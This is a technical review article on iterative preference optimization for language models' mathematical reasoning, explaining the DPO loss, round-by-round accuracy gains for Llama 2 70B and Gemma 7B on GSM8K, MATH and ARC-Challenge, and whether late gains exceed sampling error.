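# Round-by-round results of iterative preference optimization on mathematical reasoning

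## What one round does and how its gain is measured

Iterative preference optimization trains a language model in rounds on solutions that the model itself has written. In each round (many papers say "iteration"), the model writes several solutions to every problem in a training set, some procedure marks the better and the worse ones, and training makes the better ones more probable relative to the worse. The resulting model writes the solutions for the next round. The method comes from work on chat assistants, where the marks come from people or from a learned judge, a second model that scores responses. Marking can be simpler in mathematics because a school problem has one correct final answer, so a short program can mark a solution right or wrong by comparing its answer with the reference answer.

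Researchers who use iterative preference optimization usually publish the model's accuracy after every round. These scores show how much a model can gain from training on its own graded solutions before further rounds stop helping. To interpret them, readers need to know what happens inside a round and how large a gain must be to be meaningful.

### From one problem to a new model

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran the loop on the conversation-tuned version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Their training problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In one of them, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. The reference solution, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), is 48 / 2 = 24 clips in May and 48 + 24 = 72 clips altogether.

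The prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and then a line that begins with "Final answer". The model writes 30 solutions at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word). At zero it always chooses the most probable token, whereas at 0.8 the solutions differ. Suppose 17 solutions end in 72, and the other 13 end in either 24, because they leave out April, or 144, because they double where they should halve.

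The answer check gives 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. It doesn't score the reasoning, so a muddled solution that happens to reach the right answer counts as correct (a false positive).

Pang and colleagues then build preference pairs, each made of one right ("chosen") and one wrong ("rejected") solution to the same problem. They go down the lists of right and wrong solutions in parallel until they have ten pairs, restarting a list from the top when it runs out. Natalia's problem gives ten pairs without repeating any solution. If the model solved a problem only three times in 30, they reuse those three right solutions against ten different wrong ones. They drop a problem for that round if all 30 solutions are right. When the model never solves a problem, they use the human-written reference solution as the right one. After they also remove overlong texts,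 about 7,500 problems yield 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

Training starts from the current model and runs for at most 5,000 updates of 16 pairs each. Pang and colleagues hold back 1,000 training problems to choose the number of updates, then train again for that number with the 1,000 included. The new model generates 30 new solutions to each of the same problems, and the next round trains only on pairs drawn from these solutions. In the third and fourth rounds, they raise the temperature to 1.3, hoping the improved model will still make enough mistakes to learn from.

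Other teams set up their rounds differently. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), Xiong, Shi and colleagues divided about 60,000 problems into three separate parts, so that every round used new problems, and took one pair per problem. The previous round's model wrote a third of the solutions, to add variety. Each round contained 15,000 to 20,000 pairs, roughly a third of what Pang and colleagues used. Because the amount of training in a round varies, curves from different papers can't be compared directly round by round.

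### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, turns a pair into a loss, the number that training pushes down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)]\big), \qquad d(y) = \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen solution and $y_l$ the rejected one. The term $p(y)$ is the probability that the model being trained writes the whole solution $y$ when given the problem, which is the product of the probabilities of the solution's tokens. The term $q(y)$ is the probability of the same solution under the reference model, which is frozen during training. The logarithm $d(y)$ measures how much more or less probable the solution is under the model being trained than under the reference. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between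 0 and 1. Larger values of the constant $\beta$ keep the model closer to the reference. Pang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 on GSM8K.

At the start of the first round, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is one half, and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of a right solution by 5 and lowers that of its wrong partner by 15, the difference is 20, which $\beta$ scales down to 2, and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the right solution fell by 5 and that of the wrong one by 25, because only the difference counts. The loss can therefore fall while right solutions become less probable, which is why some teams add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term that directly raises the probability of the chosen solution.

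Each gradient update raises the log-probability of the chosen solution and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update depends on how badly the model still ranks the pair. In the example, the weight is 0.5 at the start and about 0.12 when the scaled difference reaches 2, so pairs that the model already separates well have little further effect.

Rafailov and colleagues derived the formula from a standard problem in reinforcement learning: find the model that earns the highest expected reward $r$, minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model. That problem has an exact solution,

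$$p^*(y) = \frac{q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$, a separate constant for each problem, makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(p^*/q) + \beta \log Z$. Nobody can compute $Z$ in practice, because it sums over every possible text, but both members of a pair answer the same problem and the term cancels in their difference. The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, under which a rater prefers one response to another with probability $\sigma$ of the difference in reward. Put the two together and the DPO loss follows.

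The Bradley–Terry model gives each preference a probability, which suits human raters because they are sometimes inconsistent. An answer check always labels the correct solution as the preferred one, so no finite difference in reward fits the labels perfectly, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Researchers therefore have to use a limit on updates and results on held-out problems to decide when to end the round.

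When training runs for several rounds, the reference model can either stay fixed as the starting model or be replaced each round by the model from the end of the previous one, as Pang and colleagues did. According to Xiong and colleagues, a fixed reference keeps every round's search near the starting model, while replacement limits each step but lets the steps add up. If every round reached the exact optimum for the same reward, the model after $T$ rounds with replacement would be proportional to $p_0\,e^{Tr/\beta}$, where $p_0$ is the starting model. A fixed reference would give the same result only with $\beta$ divided by $T$. Real rounds stop well short of the optimum, but replacement still allows more movement away from the starting model. Xiong and colleagues describe a trade-off in which replacement favours accuracy on the kind of problem used in training and a fixed reference helps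 to preserve other skills.

### Imitation and online reinforcement learning

Repeated training on correct solutions alone predates the preference version. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model attempt every training problem, fine-tuned on the solutions with correct answers, then repeated the process using the improved model to generate solutions. Each time, they fine-tuned the original pretrained model to avoid overfitting, whereas Pang and colleagues continue from the latest one. When the model fails a problem, STaR shows it the correct answer as a hint, asks for reasoning that leads there, and removes the hint before training. On GSM8K, STaR raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from 3.1% to 10.7%, and the hints accounted for only 0.6 points of that gain.

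Zelikman and colleagues drew on expert iteration, a reinforcement learning scheme in which a model imitates the output of a stronger but slower procedure and then helps to produce the next batch. In their version, the expert is the model itself plus a filter that checks answers. Two related methods, RAFT and ReST-EM, also filter sampled solutions and imitate those that remain.

All of these methods discard the wrong solutions. STaR makes no use of the 13 failed attempts at Natalia's problem, while DPO can use each of them as a rejected response. Pang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on right solutions also raised the probability of wrong ones, almost to the same level, presumably because the two kinds of text have much in common. Preference training widens the gap between their probabilities. As with imitation, though, the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves unless someone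 supplies a hint or a finished solution.

Online reinforcement learning differs mainly in using solutions from a more recent version of the model. Its most common form for mathematics is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of solutions from the reward of each. If 17 of 30 solutions are correct, the average is 0.57, so each correct solution gets a weight of +0.43 and each incorrect one −0.57. The model is updated immediately, and the updated model writes the next solutions. If the solutions in a group are all correct or all incorrect, every weight is zero and the problem contributes nothing, just as it would yield no pair in DPO.

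By contrast, the last pairs in one of Pang and colleagues' rounds come from a model up to 5,000 updates out of date. Lanchantin and colleagues treat the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model as an adjustable setting, $s$. Online training has $s = 1$, and training on a single batch of solutions written beforehand has $s = \infty$. Training in rounds lies between the two, with infrequent refreshes. The choice of $s$ is independent of the loss, and DPO also works with $s = 1$.

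### The test sets and the scores

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, OpenAI, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 7,473 training and 1,319 test problems written by people. The problems take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% contain serious errors, so the practical ceiling is slightly below 100%.

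MATH is harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Answers may be fractions, matrices or formulas, so the check needs rules for treating equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as equal. The models tested in 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a university student who disliked mathematics scored 40% and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. Some later experiments use MATH500, a subset of 500 test problems.

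Leading models have since saturated GSM8K and MATH, so researchers now test them on harder problems, such as the Olympiad-level ones in *MathNet* (2026), where Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 78.4% and GPT-5 scored 69.3%. GSM8K and MATH remain useful for comparing training methods on weaker models, which still have room to improve.

Papers report three kinds of score on these sets. Greedy accuracy is the share of problems that the model solves when it always takes the most probable next token. Majority-vote accuracy is the share it solves when it writes many solutions at a higher temperature and only the most common final answer is graded. Pass@n is the share of problems for which at least one of n sampled solutions is right. The table shows how far these scores can diverge, using three real GSM8K problems and invented model answers.

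| Problem and correct answer | Greedy answer | Five sampled answers | Majority vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natalia's clips: 72 | 72 | 72, 72, 144, 72, 24 | 72 | yes |
| Beth's cookies: 6 | 8 | 6, 8, 6, 6, 12 | 6 | yes |
| Tina's sodas: 11 | 36 | 36, 11, 36, 25, 36 | 36 | yes |

Greedy accuracy is one in three, majority-vote accuracy is two in three, and pass@5 is 100%. A user could run a majority vote with five times the compute. Pass@n requires the answer key to pick out the right solution, so it indicates what the model can solve within n attempts but is a poor guide to what a user would get. Single-guess accuracy and pass@n can even move in opposite directions. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on GSM8K for many passes over the data, its accuracy with one guess kept rising while its success rate with 100 guesses fell sharply, because the guesses became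 too alike.

### How large a gain is

The simplest measure of a gain is the difference in percentage points. Over four rounds, Pang and colleagues raised greedy-decoding accuracy on GSM8K from 55.6% to 81.6%, a gain of 26 points. They also describe this as a 47% increase, which is relative to the starting accuracy, not a gain of 47 points.

A gain in percentage points counts the same anywhere on the scale, although the last few problems are usually the hardest. Measuring the share of remaining errors removed corrects for this. The same 26 points eliminate 59% of the original errors. A later step from 90% to 94% would add only 4 points but eliminate 40% of the remaining errors. Gains at the low end remove a smaller share, so a rise from 12% to 18% on MATH removes just 7% of the errors. Both measures are equally correct, but a curve that flattens in points may flatten much less in share of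 errors removed.

Both ignore chance. A test set is a sample of the problems that someone could have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent problems as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 81% on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{1319}} \approx 0.0108,$$

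or about 1.1 points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side, from roughly 79% to 83%. On the full MATH test set a model at 50% has a standard error of 0.7 points. On MATH500 it is 2.2, so a gain of two or three points there is weak evidence.

Comparing two rounds by their separate error bars combines two standard errors of 1.1 points into one of 1.5, so only a gain of about 3 points would clear the conventional 5% threshold. This is needlessly strict because both models answered the same problems, and the same ones are mostly hard for both. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the two models' scores on each problem.

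A gain of half a point on GSM8K is a net seven problems. The new model might solve 60 problems that the old one missed and miss 53 that the old one solved. The standard error of the difference is then 0.8 points, which is larger than the gain, so the gain could easily be due to chance. If the new model instead solves seven more problems and loses none, the probability of a result this lopsided arising by chance is under 2% by a sign test. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the problem-by-problem results.

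*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb for papers that report only average scores. Based on comparisons of many pairs of models, it puts the paired standard error of a difference at about the standard error of one model's score. By this rule, when accuracy on GSM8K is near 81%, a gain must exceed roughly 2 points to be detectable. Successive rounds of one model may well be more alike than Wang's typical pair, which would make smaller gains detectable.

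Sampling more answers per problem also reduces noise. Wang distinguishes noise due to the choice of problems from noise due to variation in the model's answers to a given problem. On MATH500, the first is typically less than half the second, so averaging over many answers per problem can cut the total by more than half. Lanchantin and colleagues average over 50 solutions per problem, but this gives average accuracy under sampling, which may differ from greedy accuracy. Sampling from one finished model also cannot measure variation between training runs, and a second run with a different random seed might have produced a different curve.

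## Llama 2 70B over four rounds on GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge

Earlier versions of iterative preference optimization improved chat assistants but brought only modest gains on reasoning problems, and sometimes losses. Pang and colleagues obtained much larger gains by marking solutions by their answers and adding an NLL term to the DPO loss. They ran four rounds on GSM8K, three on MATH and three on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, using the same starting model for each dataset.

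ARC-Challenge differs from the mathematics sets in two ways that affect training. Most questions have four options, so a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and false positives are likely to be common. The set also has no written solutions, so a training question that the model never answers correctly drops out of that round. On GSM8K, the human-written solution replaces the missing correct one.

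| | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | about 7,500 | 7,500 | about 7,700 |
| Solutions sampled per problem | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Pairs per problem | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Temperature, rounds 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Temperature, later rounds | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Pairs per round | 55,000–60,000 | about 75,000 | 20,000, then 11,000, then 5,000 |
| Most updates per round | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |

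Pang and colleagues tuned the constant $\beta$ and the weight of the NLL term in the first round and kept those values afterwards. They let only the number of updates vary between rounds.

### Accuracy by round

The scores below are test-set accuracy with greedy decoding. The last column gives 1.96 times the standard error of the previous round's score, which is the smallest gain that would be significant at the 5% level under Wang's rule of thumb.

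| Test set | Round | Accuracy | Gain in points | Remaining errors removed | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Start | 55.6% | | | |
| | 1 | 73.1% | 17.5 | 39% | 2.7 |
| | 2 | 78.0% | 4.9 | 18% | 2.4 |
| | 3 | 81.1% | 3.1 | 14% | 2.2 |
| | 4 | 81.6% | 0.5 | 3% | 2.1 |
| MATH | Start | 12.5% | | | |
| | 1 | 17.7% | 5.2 | 6% | 0.9 |
| | 2 | 19.9% | 2.2 | 3% | 1.1 |
| | 3 | 20.8% | 0.9 | 1% | 1.1 |
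| ARC-Challenge | Start | 77.8% | | | |
| | 1 | 84.8% | 7.0 | 32% | 2.4 |
| | 2 | 86.2% | 1.4 | 9% | 2.1 |
| | 3 | 86.7% | 0.5 | 4% | 2.0 |

The first round accounts for 67% of the total gain on GSM8K, 63% on MATH and 79% on ARC-Challenge. Gains shrink both in points and as a share of remaining errors, so the flattening is not just because the remaining problems are harder to convert into points. GSM8K flattens later when measured by share of errors. Its third round looks clearly weaker than its second in points, but it removes nearly as large a share of the remaining errors (14% against 18%), and that share drops sharply only in the fourth round.

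On MATH, each round's gain is about 0.4 times the previous round's. If that ratio held indefinitely, all rounds after the third would together add about 0.6 points, and accuracy would level off slightly above 21%. Three gains are too few to establish this pattern, but they suggest that a fourth round was likely to add little.

A low starting score can inflate the first gain if the model can do the mathematics but fails to follow the answer format. This probably matters little on GSM8K, where Meta measured 56.8% for Llama 2 70B with eight worked examples in the prompt, close to the 55.6% that Pang and colleagues measured without examples. The final score is also similar to those of MetaMath and WizardMath, which trained models of the same size and class on enlarged sets of problems and reached 82.3% and 81.6%. A ceiling near 82% may therefore reflect the model as well as the training method,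 although Pang and colleagues expected their method to complement training on enlarged problem sets.

### Which late gains exceed sampling error

Four of the ten gains fall short of the threshold: the fourth round on GSM8K, the third on MATH, and the second and third on ARC-Challenge. The last two rounds on ARC-Challenge together add 1.9 points, less than the 2.1 needed. The second and third rounds on GSM8K and the second on MATH clear the threshold.

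The threshold depends on how similarly the two models perform on individual problems. Miller gives the standard error of a difference between models A and B as

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their results across problems. If the two models have equal standard errors, Wang's rule amounts to a correlation of 0.5. The third-round gain on MATH would become significant at a correlation of about 0.68, and the second-round gain on ARC-Challenge at about 0.76. Both values seem possible for successive rounds of one model. The final gains on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge would need a correlation of about 0.97, meaning that the two models succeed and fail on almost exactly the same problems. Pang and colleagues report only overall scores, so readers can't compute the actual correlations.

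The direction of the changes is some further evidence of improvement in the late rounds. If none of the four small gains were real, the GSM8K score would still rise half the time, as would the MATH score, and the three ARC-Challenge scores would be in rising order one time in six, so all of this would happen together about once in 24 tries. Some improvement is therefore more likely than none. However, this calculation overstates the evidence, because researchers tend to stop when a curve flattens, so published curves are less likely to include a fall.

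A steadily rising curve can also give false confidence because every version of the model is tested on the same problems. Wang points out that the curve's smoothness therefore cannot show how much the scores would change with a different sample of problems. On a small test set, a curve that never dips can still reflect peculiarities of the problems.

### More rounds or more data

A second round trains the model on another 55,000 to 60,000 pairs generated by a better model, so either the extra data or the better source could raise accuracy. To separate these effects, Pang and colleagues repeated the first GSM8K round with twice as many pairs per problem, using additional solutions from the starting model. Accuracy reached 74.8%, compared with 73.1% after the ordinary first round and 78.0% after two rounds.

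Extra data therefore accounts for at most about a third of the second round's gain (1.7 of 4.9 points), if the doubled run made full use of its pairs. Those 1.7 points are within sampling error. The remaining 3.2 points exceed the roughly 2.3 needed for significance, which supports Pang and colleagues' view that the updated model matters more than the number of pairs.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of fresh solutions, because a second round also replaces the reference model and allows up to 5,000 more updates. At 16 pairs per update, one pass through the doubled data would take roughly 7,000 updates, and Pang and colleagues don't mention a higher limit for that run. If the 5,000-update limit applied, the model wasn't trained on about a third of the doubled data.

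Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, ran a similar comparison with equal numbers of sampled solutions and three random seeds per method. The study trained Qwen3-4B-Base only on correct solutions to counting puzzles whose answers a program can compute. In one version, the starting model wrote 192 solutions to each of 73 problems in a single batch. In the other, the latest model wrote 64 solutions per problem in each of three rounds. Accuracy on 300 test problems averaged 66.9% with one batch and 70.1% with three rounds, a difference of 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.2).

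This agrees with the GSM8K result, and using multiple seeds makes it less dependent on one lucky run. The evidence is still modest, because the three-round version took 18% more updates and the difference was only 0.3 points on a set of harder puzzles. Chaudhry also found that evaluating the same trained model on a different machine could change its test score by up to 2.3 points.

### Imitation and majority votes

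Pang and colleagues compared their first round of preference training with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GSM8K. SFT on human-written solutions reached 63.5%. SFT on the model's own correct solutions, which corresponds to one round of STaR, reached 65.2%, or 66.9% with twice as much data. One round of preference training, using DPO with an NLL term, reached 73.1%. Its 7.9-point advantage over STaR is far larger than sampling error. Without the NLL term, DPO reached only 61.8%.

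On MATH, training on the chosen solutions alone came much closer to matching preference training than it did on GSM8K. It raised accuracy from 12.5% to 16.8%, compared with 17.7% after one round of preference training. This 0.9-point gap is too small to distinguish from chance, so the model could have made most of its first-round progress on MATH without learning from rejected solutions. The gap on ARC-Challenge was more like the one on GSM8K, with 79.8% for training on chosen solutions alone and 84.8% for preference training.

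Pang and colleagues ran imitation for only one round. Their results show that preference training did better in the first round, but not whether more rounds of imitation would have leveled off at a lower level or slowly caught up.

They also took majority votes over 32 solutions sampled at a temperature of 0.8. The table compares the starting model with the model after the last round.

| Test set | Greedy, start | Vote, start | Greedy, end | Vote, end |
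|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6% | 70.7% | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| MATH | 12.5% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 29.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 82.9% | 86.7% | 87.9% |

The gains can't come only from training the model to give, in one attempt, the answer it would already have chosen by vote. The trained model's single greedy answer was more accurate than the starting model's vote on all three sets, after one round on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge and after two on MATH. Accuracy by vote also improved, by 18 points on GSM8K and by 10.3 on MATH.

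Voting's advantage over greedy decoding fell from 15.1 points to 7.1 on GSM8K and from 5.1 to 1.2 on ARC-Challenge, but grew from 6.3 to 8.3 on MATH. Greedy accuracy on MATH was levelling off near 21%, while the model's most common answer was correct on 29% of problems. After three rounds of training, the model could still solve a good number of MATH problems that greedy decoding got wrong.

### The number of pairs

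Gains may shrink over successive rounds because a better model makes fewer mistakes, which leaves less to train on. The ARC-Challenge results fit this explanation well. The number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000, which Pang and colleagues attribute to a lack of wrong answers. At 20 pairs per question, that is about 1,000, 550 and 250 questions out of 7,700, so roughly 97% of the training questions contributed no pairs by the third round. Gains also fell, from 7.0 points to 1.4 and then 0.5.

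A shortage of pairs cannot fully explain the smaller gains in later rounds, because the other two sets supplied about the same number of pairs each time. GSM8K supplied 55,000 to 60,000 pairs in every round, but its gain fell from 17.5 points to 0.5. MATH supplied about 75,000 in every round, and its gain fell from 5.2 points to 0.9. Wrong solutions are unlikely to have been scarce on MATH, since the model still failed four-fifths of the test problems.

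The number of GSM8K pairs stayed stable partly because of the experiment's design. To keep the amount of data from varying, Pang and colleagues randomly sampled about 60,000 pairs whenever more were available. They also reused solutions to fill each problem's quota of ten pairs, which kept the total up. If the model solves a problem in 28 of 30 attempts, each of the two wrong solutions appears in five of the ten pairs. As the model improves, more problems have only a few wrong solutions, so the same number of pairs contains fewer distinct mistakes. On MATH, where the model usually fails, the correct solutions are more often the ones repeated. The training data may therefore have become less varied even where its quantity did not fall, but Pang and colleagues do not report the number of distinct solutions.

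*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) later provided a cleaner comparison on this point. As a baseline for a different method, it reran Pang and colleagues' procedure for two rounds on the base version of Llama 3 8B. It sampled eight solutions per problem at a temperature of 0.7, and eight more at 1.2 to find wrong answers once the model had become more consistent. The number of training problems that yielded usable pairs rose from 4,400 in the first round to 5,700 in the second on GSM8K, and from 2,700 to 3,000 on MATH.

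Accuracy again rose less in the second round than in the first. On GSM8K it went from 41.2% to 61.4% and then 64.3%, so the gain fell from 20.2 points to 2.9 even though the number of problems grew by almost a third. On MATH it went from 14.5% to 18.6% and then 20.3%. These gains were in greedy accuracy. The accuracy of majority votes over eight solutions stopped improving after the first round, at about 73% on GSM8K and 27% on MATH.

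Pang and colleagues think the decline is more likely due to using the same problems in every round, which may limit how much there is to learn. They did not test this by introducing new problems in later rounds.

### What a single run leaves open

Pang and colleagues ran each experiment once because fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model is expensive, so the error bars above leave out variation between training runs. That variation can be substantial. Standard deviations across seeds were about 1 point for Chaudhry's imitation runs and 0.5 to 3.9 points for the online reinforcement learning runs. The spread was more extreme in *Projected Distillation* (2026), where three separately trained versions of one model scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH500. That paper used a different training method, and nothing suggests that Llama 2 was as unstable, but its results show that a single run may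 reveal little about a method.

Variation between runs particularly affects claims about where the plateau begins, because each round starts from the previous round's model and its gain is measured from that model's score. Suppose the third GSM8K round scored 1 point higher than usual by chance. Its typical gain would then be 2.1 points instead of 3.1, and the fourth round's might be 1.5 instead of 0.5. The curve would still flatten, but more gradually, and a fifth round might look worthwhile. Variation between runs doesn't explain the large drop in gains after the first round, which is many times the size of any plausible variation between similar runs.

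The change in temperature complicates the curve too. At a higher temperature the model makes more varied mistakes, which could make a round more useful, but its correct solutions may also become less typical of what it writes under greedy decoding. The third round differs from the second in both temperature and starting model, so the experiment can't separate their effects. On GSM8K, however, the gain also fell between rounds at the same temperature, from 17.5 to 4.9 points between the two at 0.8 and from 3.1 to 0.5 between the two at 1.3. Temperature therefore can't account for the overall decline, though it may have raised or lowered the third round's gain. On MATH and ARC-Challenge, only the fall from the first round to the second is unaffected by the change in temperature.

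Pang and colleagues tested one model. The Llama 3 rerun extends the result to a smaller and newer model, but that model also comes from Meta. The rerun's two rounds are too few to show where the gains level off.

They also discarded each round's pairs before the next and suggested that keeping them might help. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) adopted that idea for a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites computer-checked proofs, for example to shorten them. They mix old solutions with new ones in every round to keep the model's output from becoming too uniform. They also check the entire proof and reward improvement over the original, so their results don't show how much the discarded pairs would have helped Llama 2 on GSM8K or MATH.

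## Gemma 7B with a Python interpreter over three rounds

In Pang and colleagues' experiments, which reused the same problems in every round, Llama 2 gained less than a point on each benchmark in the last round. Xiong and colleagues trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B, the instruction-tuned version of a small open model from Google, which instead gained more in the third round than in the second on both GSM8K and MATH. Their model could run Python code while working on a problem, and each round used a new batch of problems.

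### Solving a problem in turns

A solution consists of up to six turns. In each turn the model writes some reasoning and, optionally, a short program to calculate something. The interpreter runs the program and returns the printed output or an error message, which the model reads before its next turn. The interpreter also reruns the code from earlier turns, so variables stay available. The solution ends when the model gives a final answer.

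In one example from Xiong and colleagues, the model must find $a+b$ given that a piecewise function is continuous. The function is $ax+3$ for $x$ above 2, $x-5$ from −2 to 2, and $2x-b$ below −2. The model first reasons that neighbouring pieces must meet at 2 and −2, then writes code that sets them equal and solves for $x$. The interpreter returns $-8/(a-1)$ and $b-5$. In its second turn, the model sets these expressions equal to 2 and −2, and the interpreter solves for $a=-3$ and $b=3$. The model then answers 0.

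Before the first round, Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 510,000 solutions of this kind, which Mixtral-8x7B, a larger open model, had written for the GSM8K and MATH training problems. Gemma therefore started at 77.5% on GSM8K and 46.1% on MATH, far above Llama 2, which started at 55.6% and 12.5% without an interpreter or any such fine-tuning. Readers can compare the shapes of the two models' curves, but not the scores directly.

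### Why the loss skips the interpreter's output

A finished solution mixes text that the model wrote with text that the interpreter returned. The DPO loss depends on the probability of the whole solution, which is now a product of two kinds of factor: the probability that the model writes each turn, and the probability that the interpreter returns each output. The second kind is the same whichever model wrote the code, so it cancels when the loss divides the trained model's probability by the reference model's. What remains is

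$$d(y) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{p(a_h \mid s_h)}{q(a_h \mid s_h)},$$

where $a_h$ is the model's text in turn $h$, $s_h$ is everything that came before it, and $H$ is the number of turns. The loss otherwise keeps its usual form. In practice, the training code masks the interpreter's tokens: the model still reads them as context, but they contribute nothing to the loss.

Without the mask, DPO treats the interpreter's output as text the model wrote. If the model's program for Natalia's clips leaves out April, for example, the interpreter prints 24 and the solution ends up as the rejected one. Unmasked training would then teach the model that 24 is a less likely output of that program, even though the program always prints 24 and the mistake was in the code. Bad code can also produce long, garbled error messages, and Xiong and colleagues found that training a model to predict them can badly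 damage its reasoning.

Cancelling the interpreter's probabilities doesn't by itself show that the loss leads to the best model. Xiong and colleagues work backwards from the last turn and find that the reward $r$ of a solution equals

$$r = \beta\, d(y) + V_1 + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\big(V_{h+1} - \mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}]\big).$$

Here $V_h$ is the best model's expected reward from the start of turn $h$, minus the penalty for moving away from the reference. Both solutions in a pair begin from the same problem, so $V_1$ cancels in their difference. The last sum measures how much better or worse each tool output turned out than expected. A Python program normally gives the same output every time, so the sum is zero and the masked loss is exact. A person or a search engine may respond differently each time, and training with this loss would then reinforce the model for lucky responses unless researchers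 also estimated the values $V_h$.

The experiments support masking. Three rounds of DPO without the mask brought Gemma to 81.7% on GSM8K and 48.9% on MATH, about what masked training reached after one round. Xiong and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other models, and also with KTO, a related loss that learns from individual solutions labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. The masked version scored higher in all 16 comparisons, usually by 1 to 2.5 points. Some of these differences are within sampling error, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent advantage.

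Masking has since become routine for models that use tools. *AgentMath* (2025) also applies it during supervised fine-tuning, so that the model doesn't memorize outputs the interpreter will supply. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, treats it as a fixed rule for tool results and retrieved passages.

### Accuracy by round

In each round, the models generated 30 solutions per problem at a temperature of 1.0. Xiong and colleagues dropped correct answers that came after an ignored error message, since the model had probably memorized them. Training made at most one pass through the pairs. The loss had no NLL term because adding one lowered Gemma's scores. They kept the learning rate small because a larger one made the model's reasoning collapse.

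The table gives accuracy with greedy decoding. As before, the last column is the smallest gain that would be significant at the 5% level under Wang's rule of thumb.

| Test set | Round | Accuracy | Gain in points | Remaining errors removed | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Start | 77.5% | | | |
| | 1 | 81.5% | 4.0 | 18% | 2.3 |
| | 2 | 82.5% | 1.0 | 5% | 2.1 |
| | 3 | 83.9% | 1.4 | 8% | 2.1 |
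| MATH | Start | 46.1% | | | |
| | 1 | 49.1% | 3.0 | 6% | 1.4 |
| | 2 | 49.7% | 0.6 | 1% | 1.4 |
| | 3 | 51.2% | 1.5 | 3% | 1.4 |

The first round supplied 63% of the total gain on GSM8K and 59% on MATH, close to the shares for Llama 2. The second and third rounds together added 2.4 points on GSM8K and 2.1 on MATH, too much to be explained by chance alone. Of the individual gains in these two rounds, only the third-round gain on MATH exceeds the threshold for ruling out chance, and it does so barely.

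The gain in the third round was larger than in the second by 0.4 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH, but this increase is much less certain. The difference between two successive gains depends on three scores, with the middle one counted twice, so it is noisier than a single gain. Under Wang's rule, its standard error is about 1.8 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on MATH, which is more than the observed increase on each benchmark.

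The agreement between the benchmarks adds little evidence, because both measure the same model. If the second round happened to produce a slightly weak model, it would score low on both tests, which would shrink the second gain and enlarge the third. The scores also fit a steady decline in gains quite well. On MATH, each of Llama 2's gains was about 0.4 times the one before. Applying that ratio to Gemma's first gains predicts second- and third-round scores of 83.1% and 83.7% on GSM8K, and 50.3% and 50.8% on MATH. The actual scores are all within 0.6 points of these. The results are therefore consistent with shrinking gains but don't show a plateau, and the experiment had no fourth round that could have resolved the question.

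Xiong and colleagues also report that the Python environment, numerical precision and virtual machine affect scores, especially for Gemma-1.1. They kept the setup fixed and considered the variation small compared with the overall improvement, though it may not be small compared with a one-point gain.

Two other models improved by similar amounts over the full procedure. Mistral-7B-v0.3 rose from 77.8% to 82.3% on GSM8K and from 42.7% to 47.5% on MATH. Gemma-2-it-9B gained 2.2 points on GSM8K, reaching 86.3%, and 3.5 points on MATH, reaching 54.5%.

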